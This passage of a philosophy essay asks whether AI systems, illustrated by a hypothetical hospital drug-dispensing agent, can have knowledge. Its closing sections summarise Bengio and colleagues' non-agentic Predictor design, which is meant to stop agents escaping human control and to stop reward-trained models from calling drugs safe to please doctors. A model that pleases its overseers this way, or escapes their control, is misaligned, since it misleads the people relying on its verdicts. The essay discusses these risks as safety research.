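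The evidence on guidance comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The researchers first measured models' confidence without giving them the option to abstain, so that the option could not influence the measurement, and then used these measures to predict when the models would abstain once they could. They later strengthened or suppressed the internal confidence signals, which changed how often the models abstained. They conclude that confidence plays a causal role, and they distinguish it from the policy that turns it into a decision to answer or abstain.

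This is close to what Sosa added in 2011, because the signal affects whether the model answers. It is less clear whether the signal assesses the model's competence or is an ordinary credence about the answer, combined with a rule to abstain when that credence is too low. Engineers could test this in the dispensing agent by impairing its skill at handling one class of drugs while leaving the orders unchanged. A signal that tracked the agent's skill would fall, while one that only registered how hard an order looks would stay the same. Until researchers have such results, the evidence that confidence guides models' behavior is stronger than the evidence that it reflects an assessment of their own competence.

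### Is reflection any more reliable?

Even if a model does assess its own competence, it may do so badly. Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflecting on a belief is one more psychological process, which may or may not be reliable, and that philosophers have overrated it. As Perrine presents the argument, reflective knowledge is not superior to animal knowledge, because it would be superior only if reflection made beliefs more reliable, and it doesn't. Kornblith draws on psychological research suggesting that people can't tell by introspection whether a belief came from a reliable process or from a bias such as anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls her estimate towards it.

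Kornblith also doubts that Sosa has identified a separate kind of knowledge. Someone could define "consultative knowledge" as what a person knows after asking a range of friends, but that would be ordinary knowledge with a particular history. Perrine replies that Sosa classifies knowledge by the skills it involves, and that assessing one's beliefs is a general skill that people apply to memory, sight and testimony.

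Perrine also thinks reflection can improve reliability without revealing how the mind works. A driver who knows nothing about engines can keep her car reliable by taking it to a mechanic when she notices it sounds odd. Likewise, someone who remembers that John's stories often turn out to be false can stop believing them, whatever is going on in her brain. Perrine uses these cases to undermine Kornblith's claim that reflection doesn't improve reliability, not to prove that it generally does.

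The hospital can measure this for the dispensing agent. Suppose 950 of 1,000 verdicts are right and the agent then reviews them all. If it flags 30 of the 50 wrong verdicts and 95 of the right ones, 875 verdicts remain unflagged, of which 20 are wrong, so reliability rises from 95% to about 97.7%. If it flags 125 verdicts at random, about 95% of the rest will still be right, and the pharmacist will have 125 more cases to check for no gain. A review that repeats the original verdict's mistakes is little better than flagging at random. For example, the agent would not catch the swapped blood tests by rereading the same record.

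In an earlier criticism, *Sosa in perspective*, Kornblith (2009) argues that the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can't serve the purpose Sosa gives it. Sosa then still denied that the driver among the fake barns has reflective knowledge. As Carter and McKenna report, one of Kornblith's objections was that if nearby façades don't stop her belief from being apt, they shouldn't stop her belief about its aptness from being apt either. Carter and McKenna defend Sosa's position on the ground that assessing one's barn-spotting skill requires an ability to tell whether it is working, while seeing a barn does not. The driver would notice nothing different in front of a façade, so she can't make that assessment competently. A dispensing agent that would not notice a corrupted laboratory result can't competently assess its own skill either.

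Requiring reflection for justification also threatens a regress, because each reflection produces another belief that needs reflection too. Sosa avoids this version because, in his view, animal knowledge needs no endorsement, and the assessment that turns it into reflective knowledge can itself be animal knowledge. But Grimm thinks the regress returns when Sosa explains why reflective knowledge is better. If a rational person should doubt her eyesight until she has reasons to trust it, she should apparently doubt those reasons as well.

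Sosa replies that someone who is convinced her perception is reliable can't coherently wonder whether it is. Grimm objects that she could say the same about her original belief, and then she wouldn't need to reflect at all. Grimm reports that Sosa came to prefer the answer that people are obliged to reflect only as far as they can, which isn't very far. Grimm finds this unsatisfying because a perfect being would have to reflect forever. The answer also suits software badly, since a hospital could run a hundred layers of review if it paid for the computing. A better reason to stop would be that another layer no longer improves the verdicts, which the hospital can learn from patients' outcomes without asking the agent.

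More layers would not necessarily change what kind of system the agent is. Grimm imagines a supermarket with a central system that monitors its automatic doors and shuts down the unreliable ones. The monitor responds to the doors as mechanically as the doors respond to shoppers. Grimm admits that the comparison is imperfect, since doors have no beliefs, but he doubts that adding one mechanical response to another makes the result any more the system's own doing. His doubt is about autonomy, however, and does not imply that the monitor is useless.

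### What the agent would do differently

Sosa thinks most everyday knowledge works well without reflection, and that checking every memory would be impractical. But in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* he lists settings where a stored answer is not enough, including the courtroom, the laboratory and the doctor's office, and the hospital pharmacy clearly belongs on that list.

In such settings a person can affirm, deny or suspend judgement, and Sosa argues that suspending properly depends on assessing one's own skill, shape and situation. The dispensing agent would therefore have to refer some orders that look straightforward, such as one where the record points clearly to a safe drug but the laboratory has begun to report in unfamiliar units. An agent with only animal knowledge could judge many orders correctly and still miss such reasons to suspend judgement.

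A system with reflective knowledge would also treat its memory differently. Sosa describes someone who knows who directed a film but can't say how he learned it or how good his source was. His memory may be excellent, but he can say little in its defence if challenged. Language models are often in this position because training can leave them with a fact and no record of its source. Sosa thinks that, under scrutiny, the reasons available now should take priority over a stored answer, even if the process that stored it was more reliable. So an agent that recalls that two rare drugs are safe together, but knows that its recall of rare drugs is poor, should look them up before releasing either.

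If the agent referred all 200 orders for rare drugs, the pharmacist could catch its 80 mistakes, but she would also have to check the 120 orders it had judged correctly. The better the agent could identify which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, the fewer of those 120 orders it would need to send her.

Reflective knowledge would still not settle every decision to release a drug. Navarro (2016), in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, explains that Sosa separates whether someone knows something from whether she should take it as a reason to act, and lets practical considerations affect only the second. The agent might know equally well that a skin cream and a powerful heart drug are safe for the same patient, but still have good reason to ask the pharmacist about the heart drug.

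## Must a knower be an agent?

Sosa allows a person to know a fact that has no bearing on what she does. Other philosophers hold that nothing can know a fact unless it can act on it or at least reason from it, either because knowledge itself requires this or because the belief involved in knowledge does. If they are right, the dispensing agent has a better claim to knowledge than a language model that only returns text, because the agent's verdict can lead to the release of a drug. But people disagree about whether the agent releases the drug or the hospital does so using the agent.

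### Knowledge as something to use

Frank Ramsey, who gave the early reliabilist definition of knowledge, wrote in 1929 that a belief is a map by which we steer. In 1927 he had suggested that a set of actions might be called a belief that p if the actions are useful exactly when p is true. His example was a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. The chicken can be said to believe that such caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful to the chicken exactly when they are poisonous.

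By Ramsey's formula, the dispensing agent's release of a drug could count as a belief that the drug is safe, since the release is useful only if the drug is safe. But it is useful to the patient, and as far as anyone knows, nothing gets better or worse for the agent, whereas the chicken acts for its own sake. The formula doesn't say who has to benefit, and much of the later dispute about machines depends on that question.

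Robert Stalnaker treats knowledge as information plus the capacity to use it in action. A pharmacology textbook contains more information than most pharmacists remember, but it can't use any of it. The capacity can also be partial, so that someone can use the same information more easily for one task than for another. Most people would need several minutes to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 1,591, but could quickly check that 37 and 43 do. Language models show a similar unevenness. A probe can find a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right in a model's activations, even when the model's stated confidence barely reflects it. If nothing the model does depends on that estimate, on Stalnaker's account the model doesn't know what the probe has found.

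John Hyman, in *How Knowledge Works* (1999), defines knowledge as an ability, roughly the ability to be guided by facts. Someone who knows that it is raining can take an umbrella because it is raining, whereas someone who wrongly believes it is can take one only because she believes it. The definition also gives the plausible result that the agent doesn't know the patient's kidneys are normal when the hospital's database has swapped two patients' blood tests. The kidneys are normal, but this fact doesn't guide the agent, which would have read the same result if they had been failing. For Hyman, facts can guide believing, wanting and doubting as well as action, so a completely paralysed patient can know that it is raining as long as she can expect a wet night for that reason.

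In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Hilary Kornblith argues that knowledge is a natural phenomenon, which cognitive ethologists study when they explain animals' behaviour by what the animals perceive and think. A piping plover, for example, will drag its wing as if it were broken to lure a predator away from its nest, and will watch whether the predator follows. A true belief about where the predator was is enough to explain why one plover succeeded on one occasion. To explain why plovers have capacities that let them succeed again and again, ethologists have to say that those capacities are reliable. Kornblith therefore reaches much the same reliability condition as Goldman, but he supports it by what it explains about successful behaviour.

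A machine has no biological needs to meet, so it may fall outside the phenomenon Kornblith describes. Whether it does depends partly on which sciences are used to describe that phenomenon. An account based on ethology alone is likely to leave machines out, because ethologists study only organisms. In *Cognitive Epistemology*, Stephens takes an approach close to Kornblith's but adds cognitive psychology and evolutionary systems theory to ethology.

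Galen Strawson (1994) gave a well-known case against tying the mind so closely to behaviour. He imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who take a keen interest in the weather but have no disposition to behave in any way. They seem to have beliefs about the weather, and presumably know when it is raining. If the case is possible, a knower needn't be able to affect anything outside itself. Hyman can accept this if the Watchers can still reason from what they see. It is harder to reconcile with Ramsey's formula, because the Watchers perform no actions that could be useful.

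### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) suggest that language models may have a new kind of knowledge, which the paper calls instrumental knowledge. They define it as knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of a set of abilities. For a language model, these include the ability to perform tasks in many domains. They propose that a model does this by inferring from its input what kind of task it faces and adjusting its predictions accordingly. For example, it can infer from the phrase "in summary" that a summary should follow.

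Most of people's ordinary knowledge is of another kind, which Yildirim and Paul call worldly. It relies on a world model, a simplified representation of things and how they affect one another. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can imagine how the two objects would move. A language model might say the same thing because similar sentences are common in its training data.

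Yildirim and Paul tested GPT-4 on this example. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A person who pictured the objects would hardly notice the difference between the two questions. The result comes from only one pair of prompts on a long-surpassed model, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about what current models can do.

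A thermostat doesn't have instrumental knowledge on this definition, even though it reliably registers the temperature and turns the heating on and off accordingly. It has one task, fixed by its wiring, and infers nothing about what its input requires. This is an advantage over Stalnaker's formula, which a thermostat nearly meets. The drawback is that range comes in degrees, so the definition doesn't clearly settle how many abilities a system needs in order to know something. Paul has since applied instrumental knowledge to animals as well as machines, in an article for *The Journal of Neuroscience*.

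Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that training on text alone could produce worldly knowledge too, but they offer a reason to suppose it. A network is too small to memorise its training data, so it has to compress the data, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of a process is to represent the process itself.

Their best evidence comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on sequences of randomly chosen legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position, which shows that it was using the representation.

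Yildirim and Paul are cautious about how far this extends. Li and colleagues used more than a million training examples for one small game, whose squares and moves can be listed completely, unlike the contents of the world that people write about. Another group compared how similar colours look to people with how similar a language model's representations of them are, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better. They also suggest that a model will represent the world only as finely as its common training tasks require, since detailed world models take a lot of computation. The dispensing agent might then represent quite well how the kidneys clear a common drug, but rely on patterns of wording for a drug that few documents mention.

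### Maps and traffic lights

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole proposal. They point out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools have none. In their view, a language model is a tool of this kind. It performs its users' tasks and has no tasks of its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by its users' standards. They grant that ChatGPT can seem like a writer, but say this is unsurprising because people designed it to seem like one.

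The comparison recalls Ramsey's image of a map that someone has to steer by. Unlike a language model, though, a paper map doesn't respond to questions, and it can't combine two facts to answer one that its maker never considered. A satellite navigation system can do both to some extent, yet few people think it knows the way home. So Goddu and colleagues may be right about maps and navigation systems, but the comparison alone doesn't establish what either lacks. Usefulness to people can't disqualify them from knowing, since a sniffer dog works for the police and still knows where the explosives are.

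Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction from observations can support an understanding of what it is to make something happen. For example, someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, and then green, yellow, red again can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. They cite evidence that people develop the idea of a cause from their own and others' goal-directed actions.

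Medical records show why prediction and causation come apart. In this invented hospital, doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are severely ill.

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 2 (2%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| All | 400 | 92 (23%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |

If the records omit how ill each patient was, the best prediction is that patients who receive the drug are more likely to die. But if severity is the only other thing that affects their chances of survival, the drug saves lives in both groups. More records of the same kind would make the prediction more precise but would not correct the mistaken conclusion that the drug is harmful.

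But language models also learn from reports of clinical trials, in which doctors assigned the drug at random, and from explanations of why random assignment matters. Similarly, a human pharmacist learned most of what she knows about drug interactions from books rather than from her own experiments. Goddu and colleagues can reply that she understands those books because she has made other things happen since infancy. That is a plausible account of how people come to understand causes, but it doesn't show that there is no other way. Even if the argument about causal understanding succeeds, it isn't obvious that a model needs to understand making things happen to know that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

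Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". Psychologists use it for what people and other animals learn from the outcomes of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. In the journal version of *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) instead define instrumental knowledge as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. This definition removes the confusion with lever-pressing but leaves open who is using the instrument, and if the engineers are, the knowledge may be theirs.

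Yildirim and Paul answered the letter in the same journal, with a response subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". They had already claimed in their original article that language models might have a new kind of knowledge, defined by abilities. Someone who defends this claim must explain why the new kind deserves to be called knowledge, but needn't show that models learn as animals do. Yildirim and Paul partly accept this requirement when they say that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense.

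The last step in the letter's argument is that language models are not agents, so they are in no position to do or know anything. Of the letter's premises, tools and feedback most challenge the claim that models are not agents.

### When the model acts

The dispute is partly about which system we are discussing. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, wrote that a bare language model, with no other software around it, doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was concerned with how people use and misuse words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later writing, and was not making a reductionist claim about what such systems really are. Once engineers add software that selects tokens, carries out some of them as commands and feeds back the results, the larger system has behaviour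 we can describe, and we have more basis for applying the word "know" to it.

Giving an AI system tools changes little by itself. If the dispensing agent releases drugs but never learns what happens to the patients, it has effects on the world, as a vending machine does, but it is no better placed than the person watching the lights to find out what those effects are.

Feedback makes a larger difference. A programming agent can change one line of a program, run the tests and see that an error has disappeared. It can then restore the original line and see the error return. The person watching the lights couldn't do this, because she couldn't switch off the traffic light and look at the wall again. The agent has compared what happens when it acts with what happens when it doesn't. But unless someone stores the result, the next run will start without it, because the model's weights haven't changed.

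In reinforcement learning, the outcomes of a model's actions do change its weights. That looks much more like the lever-pressing that Goddu and colleagues contrast with mere prediction. But conditioning can also produce blind habits. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work they cite, helped develop a test to distinguish habits from actions aimed at a goal. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. They return the rat to the lever but give it no food. If the rat presses less than before, it was pressing for the sake of the food, but if it presses just as often, it was acting out of habit.

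Engineers could adapt this to AI agents. Suppose they train the dispensing agent to consult a database before each release because doing so prevents errors, then tell it that the database no longer receives updates. If the agent then consults the database less without further training, it is responding to what the consultation achieves. But it could also have read that nobody should rely on outdated databases, so a better test would use invented tools with arbitrary effects that no document describes. An agent that learned those effects by trying the tools, and stopped using a tool once its effect was no longer wanted, would have much of what Goddu and colleagues call difference-making knowledge.

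Their objection to prediction would not apply to such an agent, but the claim that it has no tasks of its own would remain. They write that people learn by making the differences they need and want to make as "social, biological organisms", and no tool gives a machine needs of that kind. If the agent releases the wrong drug, the patient suffers and the agent doesn't. Engineers may lower its reward, but a reward is a number that controls how training changes the weights, and it is unclear whether that gives the agent a stake in anything.

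Perhaps only something with a stake can act for a reason. If so, Hyman's definition would exclude the agent however closely its verdicts followed the facts. But Goddu and colleagues' letter contains no argument that a system can't know that the patient's kidneys are normal just because nothing matters to it. Without such an argument, the objection is a strong reason not to treat a text predictor as someone who understands what would happen if she intervened, but a much weaker reason to deny that an agent which tests its verdicts knows some of the facts it relies on.

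### Knowing without believing

If knowledge requires belief and machines can't have beliefs, then machines can't know anything, and the argument about agency is unnecessary. The usual reason for doubting that knowledge requires belief is Colin Radford's example of a quiz contestant who correctly says when Queen Elizabeth died. In Radford's view, the contestant knows the date but doesn't believe his answer, because he thinks he is guessing.

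The use-based accounts help explain why people disagree about Albert. He can use the date to answer a quiz question, but he wouldn't bet his house on it or correct a historian who gave a different date. On Stalnaker's account, he has the information but only part of the capacity to use it. Two people can agree about everything Albert would do, yet one who focuses on his answers will say that he knows the date, while one who focuses on what he would refuse to do will say that he doesn't believe it.

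A language model that gives a correct answer and calls it a guess is in a similar state, if its training left it with the fact and it would give the same answer when asked in other ways. So its lack of confident belief doesn't show that it lacks knowledge. But Albert lacks confidence only in one date. He has many other beliefs, understands the question, and is trying to answer it. Radford's argument therefore gives no reason to think that something with no beliefs could know anything, so Goddu and colleagues could accept the argument without changing their minds about maps.

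It also matters that Albert would probably start to rely on the date once he learned that he had been right about the other questions. When the dispensing agent calls a verdict a guess, engineers can show it its record of success on similar cases and check whether it then refers fewer such cases to the pharmacist. A drop in referrals would be evidence that it had the information all along and had only lacked a reason to use it.

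### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues, whose test based on intellectual virtue was discussed earlier, also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists on what knowledge is. Of the 105 respondents, about half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Each rated statements of five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

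| Someone knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It is true and she believes it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| It is true, and she believes it with justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| She knows it in a basic sense that has no further analysis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| She reaches it through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
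| She believes it and this helps her to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues illustrate this by considering whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also said that they lay eggs and that mammals don't, which implies that platypuses are not mammals.

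A model that says mammals don't lay eggs fails Fierro and colleagues' full version of the true-belief definition, which requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes. It passes the justification test because, when they asked it to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals and acknowledged that platypuses lack some of them. It also passes the prediction test, which requires only probable success on relevant questions, since most mammals don't lay eggs. The true-belief definition may be too strict here, because people also say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a generalisation with exceptions. The justification test may be too easy to pass, because a model can produce a good explanation that had no influence on its answer.

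Of the five definitions, the one based on prediction is closest to the use-based accounts, and most philosophers rejected it. Their rejection is weak evidence against those accounts. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the definition misled people into thinking that all knowledge must serve some practical goal. It is also possible to predict correctly without acting successfully, as the traffic lights show.

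Fierro and colleagues then asked directly whether language models know things now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, but only about 38 took part, so that difference is about one person. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, while 55% of computer scientists said yes and 21% said no.

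In Fierro and colleagues' survey, only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know, though the question was broad enough to include animals. A respondent could say that dogs can know, that the language models of 2024 couldn't and that some future machine could, either because they think knowers must be agents or because they think those models merely lacked justification. None of the five definitions mentions agency, so we can't tell from the survey how many respondents had it in mind.

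## Must knowledge move its owner to act?

A tired pharmacist can know that a drug is safe and still leave it in the tray. But Socrates would have doubted that she could know that releasing it was the best thing she could do and still do something else. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), he says most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag about. He thinks that knowledge of good and bad governs whoever has it.

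Suppose a man eats too much although he knows it will make him ill, and people say that pleasure overcame him. Plato's Socrates assumes, with Protagoras's agreement, that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. The explanation then becomes that good overcame the man and made him do evil, which sounds absurd and can only mean that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. Socrates attributes this to bad measurement. Nearby pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, so a man who could measure pleasures and pains accurately would not make the exchange. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody who knows or thinks a better course is open to him will take a worse one.

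But if health and pleasure are different kinds of goods, someone could judge both correctly and still feel more drawn to the worse choice. The argument also assumes that people always want whatever they measure as best, which is a claim about desire rather than knowledge.

Aristotle thought that Socrates' view conflicted with experience. In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he discusses people who act against their judgement of what is best, a failing now usually called weakness of will. Some philosophers had suggested that such people have only an opinion about what is best. Aristotle answered that people can hold an opinion as firmly as others hold what they know.

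Aristotle's own explanation distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone without realising that the food in front of him is dry. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk has his knowledge only in a reduced sense, and Aristotle thought that strong passion has a similar effect. Such a man may still say the right things, but that doesn't show that he fully has the knowledge, since even a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. Aristotle therefore partly agrees with Socrates, because he thinks passion overpowers only a person's grasp of the particular case and not their general knowledge.

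The dispensing agent could fail in this way if it can state the rule that patients with failing kidneys must not have a certain drug, but doesn't apply it because the laboratory reported this patient's result in an unfamiliar unit. Aristotle's account fits the tired pharmacist less well, because she may have both the rule and the case clearly in mind and lack only the will to get up.

### Belief and desire

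David Hume held that belief never moves anyone without a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), this Humean theory of motivation is probably still the dominant view. On this theory, believing that an antibiotic cures an infection will not by itself move a patient to take it. She must also believe that she has the infection and want to be cured.

Humeans often argue from direction of fit. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire can persist and lead its owner to change the world. Someone who believes that a drug is in the cabinet should drop the belief when she finds the cabinet empty, but if she wants the drug to be there, she can fetch some. A single state apparently can't both give way to the facts and persist against them. Little (1997) replies that it could if the two directions concerned different propositions.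 A good person's state might be both a belief that someone's recovery ought to be promoted and a desire that the recovery come about.

This reply may work for moral beliefs, but it does not work for plain facts, which people can use for opposite aims. A nurse who wants to prevent an overdose and a poisoner who wants to cause one can both use the fact that a drug is lethal in large doses.

It helps to separate three claims about knowledge and motivation, from the strongest to the weakest:

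1. All knowledge motivates: anyone who knows something has at least some motivation to act on it.
2. Moral knowledge motivates: anyone who knows that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.
3. Knowledge serves aims: anyone who knows something is disposed to act on it when she has an aim to which it is relevant.

The antibiotic example refutes the claim that all knowledge motivates, since a healthy reader can learn what the drug cures and feel no inclination to act. The claim that moral knowledge motivates is harder to assess. It is weaker than Socrates' view, because it allows that other motives can be stronger.

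### The amoralist and the listless person

Philosophers usually discuss this claim as motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation depends on something further. David Brink, for example, calls the connection between judgment and motivation "a matter of contingent psychological fact". He adds that it could still be widespread and predictable if most people share a deep tendency to sympathise with others.

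Externalists appeal to the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them. Wallace (2001) discusses Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick, who seems fully competent at moral thinking but shows no tendency to care whether he follows his own conclusions. If those conclusions are true and well founded, Patrick seems to have moral knowledge without moral motivation.

Internalists can answer that Patrick has a motivation too weak to show, or that he isn't really making moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in "inverted commas", like an unrepentant criminal who, to get a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong". This may be true of the criminal, but Patrick has no such reason to pretend. Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who rules out a plausible explanation of people's observable behaviour must justify doing so.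 She thinks internalists can't do this without assuming internalism.

Michael Smith bases his argument for internalism on how reliably motivation follows a change of mind. If someone persuades a protester outside an abortion clinic that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls being moved by that desire alone a fetish, because a good person cares directly about things like justice and her friends' welfare. Svavarsdóttir replies that a person can have both kinds of concern, and that a desire to be moral can lead someone to care about other people for their own sake. This seems enough to answer Smith, since his argument depends on the general desire excluding these direct concerns.

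Alfred Mele's listless person is a more difficult case for internalists. In the example, as quoted in BEARS, a woman has helped her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Perhaps she still believes this, but is now "utterly unmotivated to assist him". It would be strange to say she misunderstands a moral requirement that she acted on for years. Smith, also in BEARS, explains that Mele relies on the common-sense idea that depression can sap people's motivation without changing their values.

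*Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) defends internalism by arguing that such listlessness is a credible counterexample only if it comes from the actual clinical disorder, not a hypothetical one. Internalism is a claim about necessity, so a merely possible case would refute it. But if the real disorder is our only reason to think the case possible, it matters what the disorder is like. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (2015) objects instead that the argument needs a general assumption about motivational states, which also applies to desires. For example, a depressed person may still want to see her friends but make no move to call them. If that doesn't show that desires can't motivate by themselves, the uncle's case may not show that moral beliefs can't.

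The objection defends the claim that moral beliefs *can* motivate by themselves, but not that they always do. According to *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, philosophers now regularly assume that simple internalism is too strong, and a number of internalists have added conditions. Smith requires that the person be practically rational. Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's view is true by definition and uninformative about moral judgement.

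Roskies also cites patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act accordingly, and their skin does not show the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material. She takes its absence as evidence that they lack motivation, but this is open to doubt because someone can be motivated to do something without being emotional about it. Her critics have replied that the patients are motivated, or that they lack moral concepts.

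Wallace connects motivation to judgements about reasons. In one version of the case, Patrick accepts that he has a moral obligation to help persecuted strangers and that this gives him a reason to help them, yet he feels no motivation. Wallace calls this Patrick irrational. In another version, Patrick accepts the obligation but denies that it gives him any reason to act, and he need not be irrational. If Wallace is right, a system could know what morality requires without treating it as a reason, and its lack of motivation would not show that its reasoning was faulty.

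The claim that knowledge serves aims fits all these cases. If someone offered Patrick a large reward for doing what morality requires, he would know what to do. If the woman's wish to help her uncle returned, she would not have to learn again that he is ill. The claim fits partly because it is modest. False beliefs serve aims too, so the claim doesn't separate knowledge from belief, which some use-based accounts of knowledge try to do. A defender could also explain away any failure to act by saying that the person must have lacked the aim. To avoid this, we need separate evidence of the aim, such as what the person does in similar situations.

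### One credence, different aims

If knowledge only helps an agent pursue its aims, the dispensing agent's 95% figure does not determine what it will do. Suppose two versions of the agent both have a credence of 0.95 that a drug is safe. Engineers built one mainly to prevent injuries and the other mainly to keep the queue short. Each chooses the option with the lower expected loss, measured in arbitrary units, and releasing a safe drug has a loss of zero.

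| Built mainly to | Cost of releasing an unsafe drug | Cost of referring the order | Expected cost of releasing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent injuries | 100 | 2 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Refers |
| Keep the queue short | 10 | 2 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | Releases |

The version built to prevent injuries would release the drug only if its credence were above 98%, and the other would release it above 80%. Neither knows more about the drug. Better calibration would not make their decisions agree, and a pharmacist who saw only the "95%" could not tell which version she was dealing with.

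Engineers could also leave out how bad each outcome would be. The system would then output 95%, and nothing in it would favour either releasing the drug or referring the order.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed building such a system on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that highly capable AI agents could escape human control, and suggests a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that agency comes in degrees and depends on a system's intelligence, its affordances (the actions open to it), and how far it pursues goals. A system can have some of these without the others. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, and Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals.

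*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data and some initial assumptions. Most of the data is text people wrote, recorded as claims that someone made. For example, the dataset would state that a certain patient wrote that a drug is harmless, not that the drug is harmless. The Predictor then has to explain why the patient wrote this, and one possible explanation is that the drug is harmless. If an author writes that she would do anything to survive, the Predictor should treat this as evidence about her rather than imitate the way she talks.

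The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If a hospital rewarded a model whenever doctors liked its verdicts, the model could learn to call drugs safe because that pleases doctors. The Predictor's training would instead depend only on the fixed data. Engineers could add later outcomes to the data for a new model, but only as ordinary observations to explain. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting system disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

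Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define one, roughly, as a Predictor that would make some serious harm too likely even with a safety check on its answers. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one in a million were dangerous and training raised the share at most tenfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. The mathematics doesn't establish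 how small either number is for a real network. They also give requirements for the step that turns text into recorded claims, but no finished algorithm. Their work therefore gives more support to the idea that a system could have knowledge without motivation than to the claim that anyone can build one.

Suppose someone built the Predictor, and it correctly estimated that a drug is 95% likely to be safe for a patient. Reliabilism would not require it to care about the patient in order to know this. Training that rewards only fit with the evidence would plausibly supply the functional aim at truth that Sosa requires. The doubt about whether machines have beliefs would remain. Honesty would not be enough for knowledge either, because an honest Predictor, in Bengio and colleagues' sense, reports what its data support and can be wrong if the data are poor.

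The claim that knowledge serves aims is harder to apply to the Predictor, because it has no aims of its own. The design places any aims in a "scaffold", the surrounding software that questions the Predictor and decides what to do with its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a system that proposes a software patch, where the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before anyone installs it. A hospital could likewise connect one Predictor to two scaffolds, each using a different set of costs from the table. The same estimate would then lead one scaffold to refer the order and the other to release the drug. Each combined system would satisfy the claim that knowledge serves aims, although the Predictor alone would have no preference about how its answers were used.

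### Is answering a question an action?

One objection is that giving an answer is already an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even a system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. It also describes how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, following its answer, and reporting what happened.

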